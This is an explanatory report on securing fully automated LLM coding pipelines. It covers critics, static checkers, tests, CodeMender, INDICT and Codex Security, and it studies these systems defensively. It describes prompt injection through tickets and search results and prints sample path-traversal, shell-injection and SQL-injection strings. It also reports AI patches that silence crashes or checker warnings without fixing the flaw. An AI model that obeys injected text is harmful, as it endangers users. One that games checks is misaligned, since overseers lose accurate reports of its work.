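# The security of fully automated LLM programming pipelines built from opaque parts

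## The parts of an automated programming pipeline and where trust passes between them

An automated programming pipeline is a chain of programs that turns a written request into working software. One of those programs is a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on large amounts of text and code to continue the text it receives. The model writes the code, and other programs then review, scan, run and publish it. In a fully automated pipeline, nobody has to read the code between the request and the release, so the software's security depends on how well the programs check one another's work.

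Automatic programming is older than language models. *Automatic Programming* (Lyu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) traces it back to systems that derived programs from formal specifications by theorem proving, and to tools such as FlashFill, which builds spreadsheet programs from a few examples. A specification is a statement, made independently of the code, of what the code should do. Engineers are reluctant to write formal ones, and an LLM pipeline may start from a sentence or two of English, which leaves the later steps little to check the code against.

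A typical pipeline consists of the request, the generator, the critic, the static checker, the tests, the merge and the release. At each handover, a security analysis has to establish what is passed on, who could have influenced it, and what the next part relies on without checking.

### One request, followed to release

Suppose an employee of a company with a website types, "Add an endpoint that lets users download a file from the shared folder." An endpoint is an address on a server that other programs can send requests to. The shared folder is /srv/app/files, and a user who wants the March report requests /files/march.pdf.

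The generator is the language model that writes or revises the code. The program that connects the parts usually adds standing instructions, existing code and perhaps the text of a support ticket or a web page to the employee's sentence. Anyone who can write to one of those sources can influence the generator. In a prompt injection, a model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. For example, a stranger might add a line to the ticket asking for the endpoint to work without a password, and the generator might comply.

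Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) regards this weakness as a property of the technology. Developers can train models to rank instructions above data, or mark for the model which text is data, but the NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* says these measures are added on top of a technology that does not itself separate the two. It recommends thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a system that an outsider can steer into misusing its own powers. CyberScoop cites the centre's technical director for platforms research on the mistake of joining an application's instructions to untrusted content in a single prompt and then treating the response as if a firm boundary had kept them apart. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection still ranks first among LLM risks in the 2026 list by OWASP, a non-profit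 security community.

In the example nobody has injected anything. The generator produces a short piece of code that takes whatever follows /files/ in the address, joins it to the folder's path and returns the file found there:

```
/srv/app/files + march.pdf            ->  /srv/app/files/march.pdf
/srv/app/files + ../../../etc/passwd  ->  /etc/passwd
```

The first line is what the employee wanted. In the second, each pair of dots means "go up one folder", so the path leads out of the shared folder to a system file that lists the machine's accounts. Security engineers call this flaw path traversal. The same method can reach a file that exposes the server program's environment variables, where developers often keep credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that give their holder access to other systems. An attacker who reads one can use it to access those systems directly, without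 going through the download endpoint.

MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list that numbers kinds of software weakness rather than individual bugs. *CWE-22* is the entry for path traversal, and MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks it sixth. MITRE uses the word "category" only for groups of entries, such as "File Handling Issues", which includes CWE-22, but security writers often call single entries CWE categories too.

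The flaw is common in real code. Akhoundali, Rietveld and colleagues (2025), in *Eradicating the Unseen*, searched the code-hosting site GitHub for one version of it, a simple file server much like the one above, and confirmed by attacking them that 1,756 projects were exploitable. They also asked several chatbots to write such a server. The result was vulnerable in 76 of 80 attempts, and in 56 of 80 when the prompt asked for secure code. Those chatbots, which included GPT-3.5, are now old, so the figures don't show how often current models make the mistake. But they point to an easily forgotten influence on a model's code, the people whose public code it learned from.

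The code now goes to the critic, a language model that reviews code and returns comments or a verdict. The critic may also receive the request. Its input includes any comments the generator wrote in the code, so injected text can reach the critic too. If the critic reports no problem, the pipeline treats the code as sound, although both models may well miss the same flaw. In this example, the critic reports a problem and recommends removing "../" from the file name, and the generator revises the code to do so.

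The revision follows the advice but leaves the vulnerability in place. MITRE's entry describes almost the same case, a filter that deletes only the first "../", which an attacker can defeat by adding another. Deleting every instance in a single pass also fails, because removing the two instances in ".../...//" leaves "../". A sound repair resolves the complete path to its final form and then checks that the result is inside the shared folder.

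The next part is the static checker, a program that looks for faults in code without running it. To detect path traversal, it typically traces outside input through the program and raises an alarm if that input can reach a file operation without an adequate filter. Whoever wrote the checker's rules decided which filters count as adequate. If the rule accepts any deletion of "../", the checker passes the revised file. This is a false negative, in which the checker clears faulty code, as opposed to a false positive, in which it raises an alarm about sound code. A gate is any step that decides whether a change moves on, and its miss rate is the share of faulty changes it lets through.

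Static analysis has limits that no choice of rules removes. Its miss rate is also harder to measure than its false alarm rate, as the GitHub search illustrates. The static checker that Akhoundali and colleagues used flagged 8,397 files and cleared 33,436. Their system could start 4,489 of the flagged files, and its attacks succeeded against 1,756 of those. At most 2,733 of the files it started were therefore false positives, and the true number may be lower because a failed attack does not prove that code is safe. There is no comparable figure for the cleared files. The researchers checked about 30 of them by hand and found no missed flaw, which is reassuring, but the sample is far too small to estimate the miss rate.

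The tests are the first step that runs the code. Most teams run them through continuous integration, a service that automatically builds and tests each proposed change. The service should run unknown code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can read, change or contact. *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the American standards agency NIST, mentions the file system and the network as things a sandbox usually blocks access to. The sandbox protects the machine that runs the tests, but not the customers who will later run the same code elsewhere.

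If the generator wrote both the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding can affect both, and the tests may not catch it. Even good tests cover only some inputs. Lyu and colleagues give a toy case in which the tests require a program to return 4 for 2 and 9 for 3. A program that squares its input passes, but so does one that only hard-codes those two answers.

Testing the download endpoint can miss a path traversal flaw. A tester who suspects one may request /files/../../../etc/passwd using a browser or the command-line tool curl. By default, most such tools resolve the "../" segments before sending the request, so the server receives /etc/passwd, which matches no endpoint. The server returns "not found" and the test passes, but an attacker uses a tool that sends the address unaltered. Akhoundali and colleagues think this explains how the pattern survived for some fifteen years. Under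 one widely copied version, developers warned of the flaw in 2012, 2014 and 2018, and others replied that the code was safe, in one case after testing it. The researchers avoided this problem by placing a file with random content outside the served folder, sending unaltered addresses, and counting the server as vulnerable only if it returned that content.

The change is now ready to merge into the project's shared code. It arrives as a pull request, a proposal that shows the change with its comments and check results and that a person or a program must accept. An automated merging program uses the verdicts, not the evidence behind them. Anyone who can edit the list of required checks can influence the outcome without touching the code. The merge also relies on each verdict applying to this exact version of the change, and on the change having no faults if nothing has raised an objection.

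Release builds the merged code and delivers it to users. It needs the pipeline's most powerful credentials, those that can publish under the company's name, and it relies on everything in the shared code having passed the gates. Anyone who can alter the build after the merge can bypass all the gates. In the example, the flawed endpoint goes live without any such tampering, after a critic, a static checker and a set of tests have passed it.

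### Two kinds of opacity

An investigator who wants to know why the critic accepted the half-repaired filter faces two obstacles. An opaque component, or black box, is a part whose inner workings, version or configuration the person relying on it cannot inspect.

One obstacle is the neural network, whose behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers. Nobody can yet use those numbers to fully explain why it passed this filter and would have rejected another. Lyu and colleagues list this among the reasons generated code is hard to analyse and debug. A company still has this problem if it downloads an open model and runs it on its own machines.

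The other obstacle is commercial. The customer of a hosted model often cannot see which version answered, what hidden instructions the vendor placed before the prompt, or how the vendor configured the service. A conventional static checker rented as an online service can be just as opaque, even though it contains no neural network. Vendors could remove this kind of opacity now by disclosing more, whereas making neural networks less opaque requires scientific progress.

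Vendor secrecy limits what an audit can establish, as research on antivirus software illustrates. In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) wanted to study commercial products that chain several detectors together. Because vendors keep their designs secret, the researchers built their own detector using the architecture that these products seem to share. Their measurements are sound for the replica, but how far they hold for a commercial product depends on how closely the two match, which nobody outside the vendor can confirm. Auditors of a programming pipeline that rents its models are in much the same position.

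### Autonomy and authority

"Fully automated" describes a pipeline's autonomy, meaning which steps run without a person's approval. Autonomy varies independently of authority, which is what the pipeline's credentials allow it to do. A pipeline that merges code with no human involved may hold credentials only for a test server. Another may wait for a person to approve every merge but run its tests on a machine that also stores the release key, so injected code could publish software before the approver has opened the pull request.

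OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* makes a similar distinction. It traces damaging actions by LLM systems to excessive functionality (tools the task does not need), excessive permissions or excessive autonomy. The first two belong to authority as defined here. Excessive agency ranks third in the 2026 list. In the announcement by OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, which backs the project, recommends limiting what a fooled agent can reach before it acts. That advice suits a pipeline of opaque parts because a team can list and cut the pipeline's credentials without understanding the model. MITRE likewise recommends running the download endpoint's server program with the lowest privileges it needs, so that a path traversal exposes fewer files.

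### Why sound parts can make an unsound pipeline

Suppose the generator uses a new language feature that the static checker cannot parse. The checker is specified to report faults in the files it can read and skip the rest, so it returns an empty list. The merging program is specified to merge when the list is empty. The generator is only required to propose code, because the gates are there to catch faulty proposals. All three programs meet their specifications, but the pipeline still ships an unscanned file to users.

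This is an interaction failure, meaning that the pipeline can fail even though each part does what it was specified to do. If one part would cause the harm while running alone and meeting its specification, that specification is bad. If the harm requires a part to break its specification, that part is at fault. If every part meets its specification and the harm appears only when the parts are joined, the connection is at fault. In the example, an empty list is harmless on its own, and so is merging after a truthful report of "no faults". The harm arises because the empty list has two meanings and the merging program allows for only one.

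After an incident, a team can always write a stricter specification ("the checker must report files it cannot read") and declare that the checker broke it. The test therefore gives a stable answer only if the specifications existed before the incident, and a language model's specification is often little more than a prompt.

Any staged system has to handle missing results. Akhoundali and colleagues could not start 3,908 of the files that their static checker had flagged. When they ran 30 of the most popular by hand, 9 were vulnerable. Ponte and colleagues note that designers of chained malware detectors must choose a label for every file that crashes a stage. Labeling these files malicious produces more false alarms, while labeling them benign means more missed attacks. A pipeline that merges code whenever the list of findings is empty treats missing results as benign, perhaps without anyone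 having noticed the choice.

Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024) gave an early and general statement of the problem in *SoK*, a "systematisation of knowledge", or survey that sorts published attacks and defences, for compound AI systems. These systems join several models to databases, tools and ordinary software. Banerjee and colleagues observe that research mostly examines these elements one at a time, and argue that security "cannot be achieved in isolation".

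One case concerns differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a trained model can reveal about any single record in its training data. In earlier work, a model trained under such a limit leaked training data once it became a component of a larger system. Another case combines two attacks. Planting false documents in a model's database can corrupt its answers, but administrators normally control who can write to the database. A separate bug in the software that links the model to the database can let an outsider insert entries anyway. An analyst who reviews only the document attack may dismiss it as impractical, because the bug that gives the attacker write access is in a component that somebody else reviewed.

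Much of the survey concerns hardware, and its newer attack chains are theoretical, so it shows that such combinations are possible but not how often they succeed. Connecting components can also help the defender. *Cascade* (2026) notes that a system which rephrases each query before it reaches the main model may spoil a malicious prompt that would have worked on the model directly, though attackers can combine methods against different components to get through. Ponte and colleagues conclude that testing detectors one at a time can understate security when an early stage disarms an attack on a later one, and overstate it when attackers can concentrate on the samples that evade every stage.

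Suppose two gates each miss 10 of every 100 faulty changes. The share that gets past both is the first gate's miss rate multiplied by the second gate's miss rate *on the changes that the first one missed*. If the gates err independently, 1 faulty change in 100 gets through. If they miss exactly the same changes, 10 in 100 get through, because the second gate catches nothing that the first one missed. Testing each gate separately would give a miss rate of 10 per cent in both cases.

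## INDICT and CodeMender: a code generator joined to critics and program analysis

One way to keep two checks from missing the same faults is to give two critics different jobs and have them debate before the generator revises its code. *INDICT* (Internal Dialogues of Critiques), by Le, Zhou and colleagues (2024) at the software company Salesforce, tested this design. The models they used are now several generations old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but later products combine generators and critics in similar ways. One is Google DeepMind's CodeMender, which repairs vulnerabilities in existing code.

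### How INDICT works

INDICT consists of a generator, a safety critic, a helpfulness critic and a summariser, all language models. In the experiments, the generator and the critics ran on the same model and differed only in their instructions. The safety critic is prompted to judge in a few sentences whether the code is completely safe, and to put security ahead of performance and correctness. The helpfulness critic is prompted to judge whether the code meets every requirement and handles unusual inputs, and to put performance and correctness ahead of security. Each critic is also prompted to debate the other.

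A round of criticism has four steps:

1. The generator writes a version of the code.
2. The safety critic reads the task, the code and a summary of the earlier discussion. It drafts an assessment, turns that into a search query (sometimes with a short piece of code attached), and adds what the search returns.
3. The helpfulness critic does the same, but its input also includes the safety critic's latest comments.
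4. The summariser condenses the exchange, and the generator revises the code using the summary.

The critics could query Wikipedia, Yahoo's search engine, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and a code interpreter, which runs code and returns the output. Le and colleagues withheld the interpreter during the first stage of criticism so that the critics would review the code before it ran, because insecure code can delete data or alter privileged accounts the first time it is executed. After that stage, INDICT runs the revised code, gives the critics any error messages and test results, and has them comment again. The experiments allowed five rounds, with one exchange between the critics in each. INDICT then returns the last revision, even if the critics still object to it.

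Le and colleagues illustrate the process with a request for a Python function that runs an operating-system command, with administrator rights if required, and gives an alert if the command fails. The generator's first version hands the command to a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. This creates the weakness that MITRE lists as CWE-78, in which outside input can change an operating-system command. Suppose a web page uses the function to check whether a server is reachable, and adds whatever the visitor types to the end of a "ping" command:

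```
ping -c 1 example.com
ping -c 1 example.com; cat /etc/shadow
```

In a shell, a semicolon separates commands, so the second line also prints the file where Linux stores users' scrambled passwords. Ordinary users cannot read that file, but this function can run with administrator rights.

The safety critic identifies the problem and searches for a secure alternative to Popen, the Python function that starts the command. The search returns a recommendation for the shlex module, which splits a command into a list of words but cannot run it, so it cannot replace Popen. It still helps, because Popen can run such a list without a shell, and the semicolon then has no special meaning.

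The helpfulness critic, meanwhile, rates the solution as accurate. When INDICT runs the code, the code stops with an error because it uses an undefined name. The helpfulness critic then identifies the alert functions as missing, and the safety critic recommends checking the input to the alert settings. The generator revises the code again, and Le and colleagues report that this process resolves CWE-78.

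The finished function still runs any command its caller supplies, as the task required. Whether this is dangerous depends on who can call the function, which the critics cannot determine from the task and the code alone.

An attacker could also use the search tool to influence the generated code. Text from a web page can pass into a critic's comments, then into the summary and the generator's prompt, so a page could recommend a malicious package as the "secure alternative". Le and colleagues advise users to limit the number of searches, filter the websites and run the interpreter in a sandbox. In their test on 251 prompt injections, INDICT raised the share of harmless responses from Meta's Llama 3 70B from 72.1 to 92.8 per cent. But the hostile text was in the prompt, so the test did not measure what happens when a critic retrieves such text from the web.

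### What the critics contributed

Le and colleagues evaluated INDICT on eight tasks from five benchmarks, using open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the learned numbers in the network). Only three of the tasks measured the security of ordinary code. Two came from the CyberSecEval-1 benchmark and each had 1,916 problems in C, C#, C++, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python and Rust. The third used 500 problems from CVS, a dataset that pairs each problem with a secure and an insecure answer. Three more tasks measured whether a model refused to help with attacks, and the remaining two had little to do with code. INDICT's "safety" scores cover both refusals and secure code, although a model can be good at one and poor at the other.

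With Cohere's Command R model, the share of code rated secure rose from 78.4 to 87.2 per cent when the model completed existing code, and from 68.2 to 81.0 per cent when it followed written instructions. On CVS, the share rose from 77.2 to 90.4 per cent for Command R and from 85.2 to 94.8 per cent for Llama 3 70B. The gains varied by language. Command R's score on CVS rose from 31 to 75 per cent for C++ but fell from 93 to 91 per cent for PHP.

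Le and colleagues classified code as secure or insecure with a static checker, using rules for more than 180 patterns written for the code-search tools weggli and semgrep. They did not give the critics access to these rules, so INDICT could not keep revising code until it passed the checker. However, the checker passed 72.6 per cent of the CVS samples that the dataset labels insecure. Higher scores therefore show that INDICT produced fewer of the patterns that the rules detect, but they are weak evidence about other flaws.

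The researchers ran ablations, removing parts of the system to measure their effect. The table gives results for Command R without search tools, on a sample that mixed coding problems with requests for help with attacks. GPT-3.5 judged helpfulness by comparing each output with the unaided model's, so the unaided model scores 50 by definition.

| Critics | When they comment | Safety (%) | Helpfulness (%) |
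|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 63.0 | 50.0 |
| Safety only | Before execution | 76.6 | 51.4 |
| Helpfulness only | Before execution | 66.0 | 62.1 |
| Both | Before execution | 78.1 | 59.8 |
| Safety only | After execution | 72.7 | 55.3 |
| Both | After execution | 71.3 | 72.0 |
| Safety only | Before and after | 73.6 | 61.4 |
| Both | Before and after | 81.8 | 68.9 |

The safety critic accounts for most of the improvement in safety. Used alone, it did worse when it commented both before and after execution than when it commented only before. In another set of runs, the search tools raised safety by 0.4 to 5 points, depending on the model.

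A comparison using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini supports the same conclusion. The unaided model scored 78.2 per cent for safety, a version with one critic doing both jobs scored 87.3, and the full system scored 90.9. Reflexion, an earlier method in which a model criticises its own work, scored 86.9 when the researchers prompted it to consider security. Most of the benefit seems to come from asking for a security critique, with the debate between two critics adding a few points. INDICT took three to four times as long as a single model.

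Le and colleagues released their code, published their prompts and named the open models, so anyone with enough computing power can rerun the generator and the critics. But they cannot repeat the Yahoo searches exactly, and OpenAI hosts and controls GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 was both a source that the critics could query and the judge of helpfulness, so some of the helpfulness gain may come from GPT-3.5 rating its own advice highly.

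The published results give scores for the finished code, but their largest omission is how often the safety critic approved vulnerable code. Anyone who wanted to use the critic as a gate would need to know that miss rate first.

### CodeMender's tools and judges

INDICT's critics had to guess where new code might be weak. A program that repairs a known vulnerability has an easier starting point, because it often has an input that triggers the flaw and can try that input again after the repair. Popa and Flynn (2025), in *Introducing CodeMender*, presented Google DeepMind's system for this work in October 2025. A Gemini model directs the repair, using a debugger, a source code browser, static analysis and several other kinds of program analysis:

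- Dynamic analysis observes the program as it runs, for example by checking each access to memory.
- Fuzzing runs the program on large numbers of automatically varied inputs and looks for crashes.
- Differential testing gives two versions of a program the same inputs and compares the results.
- An SMT solver takes a set of logical and arithmetic conditions and looks for values that satisfy them all, or for a proof that none exist. It could be asked, for instance, for a file length that passes the program's size check but exceeds the memory set aside for the file.

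Popa and Flynn do not say which of these tools run on a given patch, or whether a patch must pass all of them.

In one CodeMender example, a crash report described a heap buffer overflow, in which a program accesses memory beyond the end of a block it has reserved. The cause was elsewhere, in how the program kept track of nested elements while reading an XML file. CodeMender's patch changed only a few lines, but it needed the debugger and a code search to find the right ones. A size check at the point of the crash might have stopped that crash but left the underlying fault in place.

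CodeMender can also rewrite code that has no known flaw. DeepMind used it to annotate parts of libwebp, a widely used image library, so that the compiler inserts bounds checks. Attackers had earlier used a buffer overflow in libwebp to break into iPhones without any action by the owner. Popa and Flynn argue that the annotations would have made that flaw unexploitable. This protection does not require a model to recognise each bug, but a model still has to place the annotations correctly.

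Language models then review the patch. A critique tool highlights the differences between the old and new code and looks for regressions (things that used to work and no longer do). CodeMender can also call a judge, a language model set up to check whether a modified function still does the same job. If the judge reports a failure, CodeMender revises the patch.

"The same job" is hard to define for a security repair, which has to change what the program does for an attacker and preserve it for everyone else. In the download endpoint described earlier, a request containing "../" must start to fail while /files/march.pdf must still work. The code doesn't distinguish legitimate requests from attacks, so without a specification the judge has to infer what the developers intended. Google Cloud's product page, *Protect codebases at machine speed*, promises testing that ensures "program equivalence".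 No program can decide equivalence for every pair of programs. For a particular pair, a language model can give an informed judgment, but an SMT solver can sometimes give a proof.

In its first six months, CodeMender contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, the largest of which had 4.5 million lines of code. Human researchers reviewed every patch before submission. Popa and Flynn do not say how many patches the researchers rejected or how many the projects' maintainers declined. The researchers could have rejected 8 patches or 700, so readers cannot tell whether the automatic checks or the researchers filtered out most of the bad ones. The accepted fixes are public, but outsiders cannot use them to work out how often the pipeline produces bad patches.

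### From research project to managed product

Google opened CodeMender to business customers as a preview on 21 July 2026. Gerstenhaber and Viernickel (2026), in *Now in preview*, describe how it scans code for flaws, verifies them and repairs them. To verify a suspected flaw, CodeMender builds an exploit and runs it in a sandbox that the customer controls. A successful exploit proves that the flaw is real, but a customer who repairs only verified flaws may leave some dangerous ones in the code.

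According to Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview*, an agent on Google's servers does the reasoning, and a client on the customer's machine runs commands for it. A process-level sandbox around those commands is optional. Without the sandbox, a developer's computer runs commands chosen by a remote system whose prompts the customer cannot see, and the code that system reads may contain injected text.

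CodeMender's default model has already changed. It was Gemini 3.5 Flash in July, according to Poireault (2026) in *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*, and is now Gemini 3.7 Flash, according to Google Cloud's documentation. Customers can select a model by name, but Gerstenhaber and Viernickel say Google continuously updates the prompts and tools around it. Two scans of the same code with the same named model could therefore come from different pipelines.

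Google deletes CodeMender's session data after at most seven days, so someone investigating a bad patch a month later could not go back to Google's copy of the session that produced it. The customer would still have local copies of the findings and patches. Poireault reported at the launch that audit logs were only planned. Gerstenhaber and Viernickel promise "zero retention of source code data", but the documentation lists code snippets among the session data that Google keeps for up to a week.

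Google Cloud states that CodeMender never applies a patch to a customer's repository by itself and that a developer must review and approve each one. But the product can also run unattended in an automated pipeline, and it delivers its patch as a diff, a text listing of the changed lines. A customer's script could probably apply and merge that diff, so whether a developer approved the patch first would depend on how the customer had built the pipeline.

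### Automatic patches through OSS-Fuzz

OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source software, has found tens of thousands of bugs since 2016. Kilian and Ingram (2026) announced in *From Finding to Fixing* on 29 July that OSS-Fuzz would pass crashes to CodeMender and attach the resulting patches to its vulnerability reports. The patches cover memory-safety flaws in C and C++ projects. Projects already enrolled receive them unless they opt out, and Google withholds them from projects whose rules restrict AI-written code.

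Before a patch reaches a maintainer, the pipeline checks in an isolated environment that the code compiles, that the crash no longer occurs and that the project's functionality tests still pass. Google engineers then review the patch, which Kilian and Ingram call "a temporary measure during this beta phase". Once Google stops these reviews, the only people checking patches before they are merged will be the maintainers, whom Kilian and Ingram describe as overwhelmed by AI submissions.

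Whether Google can safely withdraw its engineers depends on how many bad patches pass the automatic checks. The near-zero false-positive rate that Kilian and Ingram credit to OSS-Fuzz applies to the bugs it finds, which come with a crash that anyone can reproduce, and not to the repairs. The share of patches that engineers reject after the automatic checks pass them would be much more informative. Google has the data to calculate that share, but the announcement includes neither it nor a condition for ending the review.

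Research on other repair systems suggests the share could be substantial. *PatchBench* (2026) describes a crash in a virtual machine, which runs code prepared by a compiler. The compiler was packing the code's arguments incorrectly. An AI agent added a check where the virtual machine crashed, which stopped the reported crash but protected only one of several routines that read those arguments. The compiler still produced malformed data, and inputs that did not cause a crash still gave wrong results.

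*CodeMechanic* (2026) reports a manual audit of its 51 patches, all of which had passed a replay of the original crash. The audit found that 17 broke the program's intended functions, 17 blocked the reported fault but fell short of the developers' own repair, and 17 were equivalent to that repair. OSS-Fuzz also runs functionality tests, which should catch some of the patches that break intended functions, depending on how thorough each project's tests are. Those tests are less likely to reveal an incomplete repair.

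In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious real vulnerabilities. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and made no erroneous change to the application. Few patches met that standard, and some added fragile checks that satisfied the tests without fixing the cause. The researchers conclude that highly automated repair pipelines are currently more likely to do harm than to fix the flaw. That is a strong conclusion to draw from six flaws. The researchers also varied the accuracy of the information in the prompts, which may have lowered the success rate, and newer models have since replaced both models they tested.

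Benchmark scores for newer models do not measure the miss rate of the checks that CodeMender puts around a model. O’Shei (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon pairs automated patching with exploits* that DeepMind's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 71.0 per cent for automated patching on CWE-bench. DeepMind has limited the model to selected partners, so most outsiders cannot repeat the test. A patching score also depends on how the benchmark recognises a successful repair, and Pogorelec (2026) writes in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* that scores often fail to distinguish a fixed bug from a suppressed crash.

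### How far OpenAI's and Anthropic's products act alone

OpenAI's counterpart is Codex Security, which grew out of an agent called Aardvark, as Axios reported in *OpenAI unveils Codex Security to automate code security reviews* (2026). It first builds a threat model, which describes where attackers could enter the customer's software and which data needs protection. Customers can read and correct the threat model, so they can inspect at least one influence on the verdict. Codex Security then scans the code, tries to reproduce suspected flaws in an isolated environment and proposes patches.

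According to OpenAI's help page *Codex Security*, the product is still a research preview and does not change a customer's code automatically. A person reviews the proposed patch, which can then become a pull request. OpenAI also recommends running its own Codex Code Review on those pull requests. This adds another automated check, but it comes from the same vendor, so its errors may overlap with those of the system that wrote the patch.

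The steps around that approval need less human involvement. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes the Defense Factory, a system in which each finding automatically triggers an investigation, reviewers receive tested patches with supporting evidence, and a further test checks the fix after deployment. When Anthropic introduced Claude Code Security (now called Claude Security) in February 2026, it likewise required a developer to approve each patch the tool suggested.

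A scanner's result can also determine whether someone else's change moves forward. *Codex Security CLI Goes Open Source* (2026), a guide to OpenAI's command-line scanner, shows how to connect the scanner to a project's continuous integration. Depending on the result, the pipeline passes the change, blocks it or sends it for manual review. Nobody has to confirm a pass. OpenAI has published the scanner's connecting software, but the model that produces the findings remains a hosted service.

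OpenAI acknowledges that scans can produce different results even when the configuration has not changed. The guide recommends a fixed severity threshold for blocking a merge, which makes the response to a finding consistent but doesn't make the scanner more likely to repeat the finding. Suppose the scanner detects a particular flaw in 80 per cent of runs, and each run is independent. If a developer reruns a failed scan up to twice in the hope of a pass, the flaw gets through about 49 per cent of the time, up from 20 per cent with a single scan. If the team always runs three scans and blocks the change when any of them reports the flaw, it gets through less than 1 per cent of the time. Extra runs don't help with a flaw that the model never detects.

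## Static checkers as both feedback and final test

Unlike a scanner built on a language model, a conventional static checker gives the same result every time it applies the same rules to the same code. It also runs quickly and takes little compute, so a pipeline can easily use the same checker first to tell the generator what to revise and then to decide whether to accept the revised code. Researchers often do the same in experiments, using one tool both to guide the model and to produce the final security score. Even if no attacker exploits the checker itself, its result is hard to interpret once a generator has rewritten the code to pass its checks.

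### How a checker finds a flaw

The simplest checkers match patterns. Bandit, a free checker for Python, converts a program into a syntax tree, a structured outline of its calls and expressions. It then searches the tree for risky constructs such as eval, a function that runs any text it receives as code. Semgrep uses rules that resemble the code they match.

CodeQL, GitHub's checker, can also follow values from one function to another (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026, *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*). This is data-flow analysis, which traces outside input as described earlier for path traversal. CodeQL's rules list the sources of such input (such as a web request), the sinks (operations that an attacker could abuse through the input, such as a database query), and the accepted filters. CodeQL misses any attack that starts from an unlisted source.

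Both methods have trouble detecting when necessary code is missing. *SPLASH* (2026) notes that a missing authorisation check often leaves no pattern for a rule to match. Suppose the download endpoint described earlier let any customer fetch any other customer's invoices. Each line might be ordinary, and the checker couldn't determine from the code which customer should see which file.

In program analysis, a checker is sound if it never misses a flaw of the kind it looks for, and complete if every alarm it raises is real. No checker that always finishes can be both for every program. Whether a dangerous line ever runs may depend on whether an earlier loop ends, and no program can work that out in all cases. A checker could be sound by flagging everything or complete by flagging nothing, but neither would be useful. Practical checkers give up some of both properties so that they finish quickly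 and raise a manageable number of alarms. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues (2024) write in *Helping LLMs Improve Code Generation Using Feedback from Testing and Static Analysis* that Meta's checker Infer can miss real faults and report faults that do not exist.

### A hand review of 1,080 programs

*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared CodeQL and Semgrep with human reviewers on 1,080 programs generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The programs came from an earlier study in which the model criticised and revised its own code. The sample had ten programs for each of 108 tasks, and each task was designed to provoke one weakness from MITRE's Top 25.

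One trained reviewer examined all 1,080 programs and recorded whether each contained the weakness its task was meant to provoke. A second independently examined 108 of them, one per task. Their agreement was very high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A faculty expert settled any disagreement that discussion did not resolve.

The reviewers judged 61 per cent of the programs secure. Semgrep cleared 60 per cent and CodeQL 80 per cent. Semgrep often cleared different programs from the ones the reviewers did, even though the two totals were nearly equal.

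| Alarm raised by | Flawed programs flagged (%) | Miss rate (%) | Alarms that were correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 34 | 66 | 67 |
| Semgrep | 54 | 46 | 52 |
| Both tools | 30 | 70 | 76 |

CodeQL missed about two flawed programs in three, and a third of its alarms were false. Semgrep missed fewer, but nearly half of its alarms were false. Firouzi and Ghafari state that Semgrep agreed with the reviewers on 65 per cent of the programs and CodeQL on 61 per cent, but their miss and false-alarm figures imply about 63 per cent for Semgrep and 68 per cent for CodeQL. On either set of numbers, the tools did little better than a checker that passes every program, which would have agreed with the reviewers 61 per cent of the time.

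A clean result's usefulness to a pipeline depends on how much it lowers the chance of a flaw. Overall, 39 per cent of these programs were flawed. The figures imply that the share was about 32 per cent among programs that CodeQL cleared and about 30 per cent among those that Semgrep cleared.

Blocking every program that either tool flagged would have missed about 42 per cent of the flawed programs. If the tools' misses had been independent, the figure would have been 30 per cent, so the tools evidently tend to miss the same programs.

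These are short programs from a single model that is now old, and the reviewers looked only for the target weakness, so a program they called secure may contain a different flaw. Miss rates also depend heavily on the kind of task. Lunghi and colleagues ran Semgrep and Bandit on working programs written by three newer models. On SecEvalPlus, a set of tasks whose weaknesses often have no recognisable pattern, the checkers flagged only 4 to 6 per cent of the insecure programs. On RiskyPy, whose designers had kept only tasks that triggered warnings from the checkers, they flagged 80 to 94 per cent. A team cannot assume that a miss rate from either benchmark holds for its own code.

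Research on secure code generation still relies heavily on static checkers. Firouzi and Ghafari list nine studies from leading software engineering venues in 2025. Eight used static checkers, and four of the nine involved no manual inspection.

### Silencing a warning without repairing the flaw

A revision can remove a static checker's warning in several ways, and only some of them make the program safer. *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop* (Blyth, Licorish and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Python function that counts the rows of a database table whose name the caller supplies. The first two versions below come from that example, and the third is a hypothetical alternative.

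```
# 1. Original: Bandit warns of possible SQL injection
query = f"SELECT COUNT(*) FROM {table_name}"
cursor.execute(query)

# 2. GPT-4o's revision: the warning is gone
cursor.execute("SELECT COUNT(*) FROM ?", (table_name,))

# 3. Another possible revision
query = " ".join(["SELECT COUNT(*) FROM", table_name])
cursor.execute(query)
```

The original is dangerous because the caller's text becomes part of a database command. Suppose a website passes a visitor's input to this function, and the visitor types:

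```
users WHERE name = 'admin' AND password LIKE 'a%'
```

The function returns 1 if the administrator's stored password begins with "a" and 0 otherwise. The visitor can recover the password one character at a time by repeating the test with other characters.

GPT-4o's revision uses a placeholder, the standard defence against SQL injection, and Blyth and colleagues count the warning as resolved. However, the example's database, SQLite, accepts placeholders for values but not for table names, so the revised function is safe only because its query always fails.

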